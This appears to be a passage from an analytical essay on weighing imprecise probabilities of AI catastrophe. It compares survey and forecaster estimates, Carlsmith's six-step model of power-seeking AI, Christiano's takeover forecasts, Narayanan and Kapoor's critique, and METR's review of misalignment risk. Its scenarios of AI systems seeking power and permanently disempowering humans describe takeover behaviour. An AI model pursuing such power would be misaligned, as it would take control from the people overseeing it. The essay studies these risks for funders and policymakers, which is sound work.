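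The bottom-up version considers each person separately, ignores those for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. The top-down version looks for groups of people whose combined effects clearly favor one option, and which could not be enlarged without making the total unclear. If all these groups favor the same option, it recommends that option.

The two versions can disagree. The table shows how much better or worse off three people would be under option A than under option B, according to two probability functions:

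| Person | p₁ | p₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | −1 | −1 |
| Eli | +10 | −5 |
| Fay | −5 | +10 |
| Total | +4 | +4 |

Only the effect on Dana has a clear direction, so bottom-up bracketing favours B. The total for all three is positive under both functions, so top-down bracketing favours A. One of the winning essays defends the bottom-up verdict by arguing that reasons to help come from particular people, and Dana is the only one with a definite complaint. The argument is appealing, but it means rejecting an option that is better in total under every function, which maximality never allows.

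The bottom-up verdict also depends on the choice of units. If Eli and Fay live in the same town and the units are towns, their town gains 5 under both functions. Bottom-up bracketing then counts the town and favours A. Choosing units is harder when people do not exist yet, because an action can change who they will be. A judge imagined using the name "Twiggy" for whoever would stand in a certain spot if the donor chose one of the options. Whether the other option harms Twiggy seems to depend on how we pick out a person.

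Both versions can also rank options in a circle. Suppose three policies affect three people as follows, and that for each entry of "±10" it is completely unclear, independently of the others, whether the person gains or loses 10:

| Policy | Dana | Eli | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | ±10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | ±10 |
| C | ±10 | 0 | 1 |

Between A and B, only the difference for Dana has a clear direction, and the total for any larger group is unclear, so both versions favour A. In the same way, the difference for Eli favours B over C, and the difference for Fay favours C over A. Someone with these preferences could pay a small fee for each exchange and end up where they started. This kind of money pump is the hardest to defend against. The person could avoid it by choosing from all three policies at once, but bracketing does not determine which to choose.

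Kollin and colleagues think bracketing may favour near-term causes because people are most clueless about effects on the far future. With those effects set aside, bed nets still clearly help the children who would otherwise die of malaria. But bracketing may not remove all far-future effects. One judge remarks in the published comments on the competition that donating to the Against Malaria Foundation seems good for some future people and bad for others, so even the effects with a clear direction may not add up to a clear total.

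Near-term causes can still include AI safety work. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, bed nets save about three times as many lives per dollar as safety work if only people now alive count. But if the risk were ten times higher and the work removed the same share of it, safety work would save more. In the earlier model, however, the AI pause may raise or lower every living person's chance of dying in a catastrophe. If that is its only effect, bracketing leaves nobody for whose sake we could choose or reject it.

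## What published estimates of AI catastrophe can support

The regulator's range from 0.001 to 0.10 was only an example. People who make the expected-value argument in public usually take their probability from a survey, a forecasting panel or a well-known expert. Those figures differ by a factor of more than a hundred, partly because the people who gave them were answering different questions.

### Surveys and forecasting panels

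The most quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of the 2,778 researchers answered this version of the question, and their median answer was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher answers. The question sets no date. It also covers disempowerment, so someone could answer 5% because they thought machines might take permanent control, while expecting nobody to die. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but as of October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as forthcoming.

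In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters a narrower question: how likely is AI to cause human extinction by 2100? The participants spent months trying to change each other's minds and mostly failed. The median AI expert said 3%, with the middle half of answers running from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%.

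The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures come from a panel it has surveyed regularly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, they estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios, one in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

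| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Progress might be slow because the technology hits an obstacle everywhere, or because one government restrains its own companies while others carry on. The experts' answers do not separate these cases, so the difference of eight percentage points by 2100 is not an estimate of the benefit of slowing AI down. The figures are also weak evidence about extinction, since a catastrophe on this definition could leave 90% of people alive. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that the median expert in the 2022 tournament gave a catastrophe of this size a 12% chance, four times the figure for extinction.

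Small changes in wording can change the meaning of a forecast. The panel's first report gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts had forecast what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. According to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute corrected the sentence after readers objected.

The estimates depend at least as much on who answers. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard put an adapted version of the AI Impacts question to their audience, the mean answer was 50.5%. They attribute much of the gap from the AI Impacts result to the kind of person who attends such an event. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, concludes that "our survey suggests not". That survey asked over 4,000 researchers what worried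 them most about AI. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance could still name something more likely, such as fraud or surveillance, so the result does not contradict the 2023 survey.

Close agreement between estimates can also mislead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports asking 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The median was 10.0%, and 90% of the estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human experts. But developers train these models on much of the same text, including news of the human estimates, so the 241 estimates are not independent and their agreement is little evidence that the figure is right.

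### Expert statements in autumn 2026

In September, Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" without giving a number. He was more specific in November, when, as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*, he opened a lecture in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By a takeover, Christiano meant that AI systems with their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that even the US president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but did not include deaths in his definition.

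A week later, in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". This is a claim about the order of magnitude. Anything above about 3% is closer to 10% than to 1% on a logarithmic scale, so the statement fits a range of probabilities at least as well as it fits exactly 10%. He also said that the risk would be significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports a three-year figure that likewise assumes AI companies take no proactive steps.

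These conditions matter more to a funder than the unconditional estimate. An unconditional 10% already includes a guess about how careful people will be. It would fall if everyone expected good precautions, even though the precautions would then be doing the most good. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, discussed below, gives the example of asteroids. If people were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to abandon the deflection programme.

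Also in September, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) objects that such a figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. The objection is fair if someone treats the figure as a measurement. The article also changes the forecast in retelling it, later giving the deadline as 2030 instead of a decade away.

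### Multiplying the steps

Some estimates come with their reasoning. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, and afford, AI systems that plan and that outperform humans at tasks which bring power | 65% | 65% |
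| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This ends in the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10%. The researcher Ben Garfinkel puts the same risk at 0.4% but still thinks it justifies major efforts. Lowering each of Carlsmith's six probabilities by about a third is enough to reduce his original total from 5.1% to 0.4%.

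The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne approach the risk by asking how humanity could survive. They consider four possibilities: AI hits a technical limit, societies ban dangerous research, powerful systems turn out to have safe goals, or people can always detect and disable the unsafe ones. On their model, humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Someone who gives each a 50% chance of working, assuming the previous ones have failed, gets a risk of 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

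Vredenburgh, in a commentary on this model, doubts that reaching one of these four outcomes would end the danger. Even if a technical limit kept AI no more powerful than it is today, AI could gradually weaken the economy, politics and the military until a shock made them collapse together, much as banks that had run down their reserves failed together in a financial crisis. If there were a 10% risk of such a collapse even when one of the four outcomes occurred, the total risk in the example would rise from about 6% to about 16%.

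Imprecision at each step compounds. If six steps each have a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, their product lies between about 0.004 and 0.26, so a factor of two at each step becomes a factor of 64 in the total. The low end matters most because the argument from high stakes depends on the smallest probability in the set.

Someone may multiply all the low ends only if a single function in their credal set assigns them all. The probability axioms allow such a function, since each conditional probability can take any value whatever the others are, but the evidence may rule it out. Suppose one step is that AI systems have dangerous goals, and the next is that developers use such systems anyway. If dangerous goals are common, there will probably be more warning signs, which makes careless use less likely. A person might accept 0.8 for the first step with 0.4 for the next, or 0.4 with 0.8, or 0.6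 with 0.6, but not 0.4 for both. If the two probabilities must add up to 1.2, their product stays between 0.32 and 0.36. With three such pairs, the product of all six probabilities lies between about 0.033 and 0.047, although each one ranges from 0.4 to 0.8.

Multiplying the low ends together is legitimate if the same consideration lowers the probability of every step. Someone who suspects that AI progress is about to stall, for example, may have reason to lower all six probabilities at once. It is also legitimate for someone with no view on how the steps are connected, because their set then includes every combination. Caution alone does not justify it, since a person who accepts only some combinations does not believe that the risk could be as low as 0.004.

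Even a person with precise credences has to consider whether the probabilities of the steps are related. If they spread their credence evenly over the values from 0.4 to 0.8 for each of the six steps, and the values vary independently, the overall probability is 0.6⁶, or about 4.7%. If all six values rise and fall together, it is about 7.4%, so multiplying the best guesses for each step gives too low a figure.

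### Four ranges that look alike

A headline such as "experts put the risk between 0.25% and 12%" could describe several different things:

| Range | What varies across it | Does it make sense to average? |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | The answers of different people | Sometimes, as a way to forecast |
| One person's distribution over models | The risk according to each model, weighted by credence in that model | Yes |
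| Confidence interval | The results that different samples would give | There is already a central estimate |
| Credal set | The probability a person's functions give, with no weights | Only after adding weights |

The 0.25% and 12% are the quartiles of the AI experts' forecasts in the 2022 tournament, so they describe disagreement between experts, who may each have had a single estimate rather than a range. On the panel's questions that let experts express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation to disagreement between experts and 49% to uncertainty within each expert's own forecast, so reporting only the spread of the experts' medians would leave out about half of the variation.

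Averaging different people's forecasts often improves accuracy because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that taking the median forecast in the 2022 tournament improved accuracy by about one standard deviation on the 38 resolved questions. Averaging does not remove errors that everyone shares. Being unsure which experts to believe is also not enough reason for a funder to average their estimates, because giving the experts equal weight means judging them equally credible.

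If someone assigns credences to several models, the probability axioms require their overall risk estimate to be the arithmetic mean of the models' estimates, weighted by those credences. Other averages can give very different answers. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) collects historical comparisons for AI. One uses humans as the precedent for the share of resources that a newly superintelligent species controls. Depending on the measure, the figures range from less than one in ten billion to 50%. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 5.99%, while their weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the figures together and takes a root, is 0.0141%, more than 400 times lower. One tiny figure can greatly lower a geometric mean. Someone who splits their credence equally between a model that implies a 10% risk and one that implies 0.001% should estimate the risk at about 5%, but the geometric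 mean is 0.1%.

Confidence intervals describe sampling error. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true figure in 95% of repeated samples. If the 1,321 researchers who answered AI Impacts were a random sample, the interval for the median would run from about the 47th to the 53rd percentile of their answers. Asking four times as many people would halve the interval's width, but they would disagree just as much and know no more about AI. Murphy and colleagues warn that the percentile bands in their charts are not confidence intervals.

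A funder could treat the experts' probabilities as the members of a credal set. Averaging them would then assume without argument that imprecision is unwarranted, because an average requires weights and the funder kept the set for lack of them. But the funder would also have to decide which experts to include, and adding one expert with an extreme estimate could widen the set almost without limit within the range from 0 to 1.

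### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail here.

Forecasters can estimate a risk from past cases, as an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the proposed precedents for AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, are no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them. Forecasters can also use a theory when an event has no precedent. Astronomers can estimate the risk that an asteroid will cause human extinction by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts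 to the frequency of large ones, and by using data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, similarly argues that people lack even a clear framework for thinking about what will happen when AI systems design their successors.

The remaining basis for an estimate is the judgement of forecasters with good track records. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record cannot show who exaggerates very small risks. They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They say that if anyone's estimates deserve weight, it is the superforecasters', which are lower.

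The tournament's early results weaken that last claim. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Over all 38 settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no significant correlation with beliefs about existential risk. So the record gives no reason to prefer either the low estimates or the high ones, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main point that nobody can tell which forecasters to trust.

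They also argue that scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that happens receives an infinite penalty, so someone with a wide range of estimates has a reason to report the higher end. They concede in a note that the best report is the mean of the forecaster's distribution, but suggest that the median may be closer to what people think of as a true belief. If a forecaster is 90% confident in a model that implies a 0.1% risk and 10% confident in one that implies 10%, the mean is 1.09%, about eleven times the median. But an expected-value calculation should use the mean, so reporting it doesn't inflate the estimate.

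Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument would hold even if the estimates were unbiased. They say a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that forbids companies to release powerful AI models for anyone to download therefore owes those companies a justification, and a forecaster's guess of 10% does not provide one. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to companies and other private decision-makers using forecasts, so a philanthropist who funds safety research on expected-value grounds can accept their argument. They do not oppose forecasting in general either. They favour forecasts of measurable milestones, and Narayanan is one of Murphy's co-authors on the expert panel.

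The best reply is that inaction needs a justification too. A government that lets companies build dangerous systems exposes everyone to whatever risk there is. Reasonable people can reject the estimate that this risk is negligible, just as others can reject an estimate of 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because restrictions take away freedom. That presumption is sensible when only the risk-taker would suffer, but much harder to defend when the freedom may endanger bystanders.

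In a related objection, a reader commented that if the estimates are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot confidently say, as they do, that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. The reader asks why policies should not also have to do good if the risk is high. In the regulator's example, the strict measure fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test because it gives up 20 units and achieves almost nothing at the bottom of the range. Doing nothing fails the reader's test because it is 30 units worse than the strict measure at the top. Using only one of these tests amounts to choosing one end of the range.

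### Unreliable numbers and firm decisions

Unreliable estimates can still settle a decision if they all fall on the same side of its threshold. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion of safety work averts 1% of the risk, while bed nets for the same money save 250,000 lives. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, and the catastrophe kills them all, safety work does better when

p × 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 > 250,000

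or in other words when the risk p is above about 0.31%. The table applies this to the published estimates, treating them all as probabilities of extinction:

| Source of the estimate | Risk | Expected lives saved by $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the group of 22 | 0.12% | 96,000 |
| Lower quartile of AI experts, 2022 | 0.25% | 200,000 |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | 0.38% | 304,000 |
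| Median AI expert, 2022 | 3% | 2.4 million |
| Upper quartile of AI experts, 2022 | 12% | 9.6 million |
| Concerned members of the group of 22 | 20% | 16 million |

Most of these estimates favour safety work, but not all do, so a funder who takes them all seriously gets no single answer. The comparison depends just as much on the assumption that the work averts 1% of the risk. If it averts 10%, the threshold falls to 0.031% and every row favours safety work. If it averts 0.1%, the threshold rises to 3.1%, and even the median AI expert's figure falls just short. None of the surveys behind this table asked what share of the risk safety work would avert, so the funder needs another source for that number.

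Sometimes it is better to ask directly about the threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American research organisation, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe was at or above the level they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. Respondents can make that judgement without an exact credence, but two people who give the same answer may have very different thresholds, such as 1% and 30%.

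Governments sometimes invoke the precautionary principle to act without a probability. The principle says roughly that they should avoid policies with a sufficient chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh objects that its advice depends on how many decisions governments consider at once. Suppose each new AI model adds an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe. A regulator who thinks 0.1% is too small to trigger the principle will permit every model, although a hundred of them carry a combined risk of about 9.5%. Even with rough estimates, the regulator could at least see how the risk adds up.

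### Official language for confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which advises governments on risks that scientists cannot measure exactly, tells its authors to judge likelihood and confidence separately. Likelihood is how probable a result is, expressed in terms with set ranges, such as "likely" (66–100%), "very unlikely" (0–10%) and "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%). Confidence runs from very low to very high and reflects how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Authors are generally told to state likelihoods only for findings they hold with high confidence. When they know less, they may give only an order of magnitude or say whether something will increase or decrease.

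The IPCC's 2021 report used this system for a possible disaster, sea level rise under very high emissions. It gave a likely rise of about 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, because scientists do not understand well enough how ice sheets collapse. A town planning a sea wall can use that statement even though it gives no probability for the worst case.

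In 2017 Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill proposed a way to connect such language to decisions. They represent a person's beliefs by nested credal sets, with wider sets expressing claims the person holds more confidently. Someone might have low confidence that the risk of an AI catastrophe is between 3% and 10%, but high confidence that it is between 0.1% and 30%. Decisions with higher stakes require more confidence, so the person should use a wider set. This explains why someone might demand better evidence for a worldwide ban on AI research than for a reporting requirement. But it also makes agreement hardest to reach when the stakes are highest, which is a problem for arguments that appeal to those stakes.

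In January 2025, the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and some thirty countries support, gave no probability for a loss of control over AI. It reported that some experts considered this outcome implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it only modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. This avoids false precision, but a government can't learn from it how many experts hold each view or what "modestly likely" means. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that figure about a thousand times too high for the label.

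In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. METR kept likelihood and confidence separate. Its best guess was that Anthropic was correct, but it found the company's report inadequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. A probability alone would have left out that reason, which matters because the next model may be more capable.
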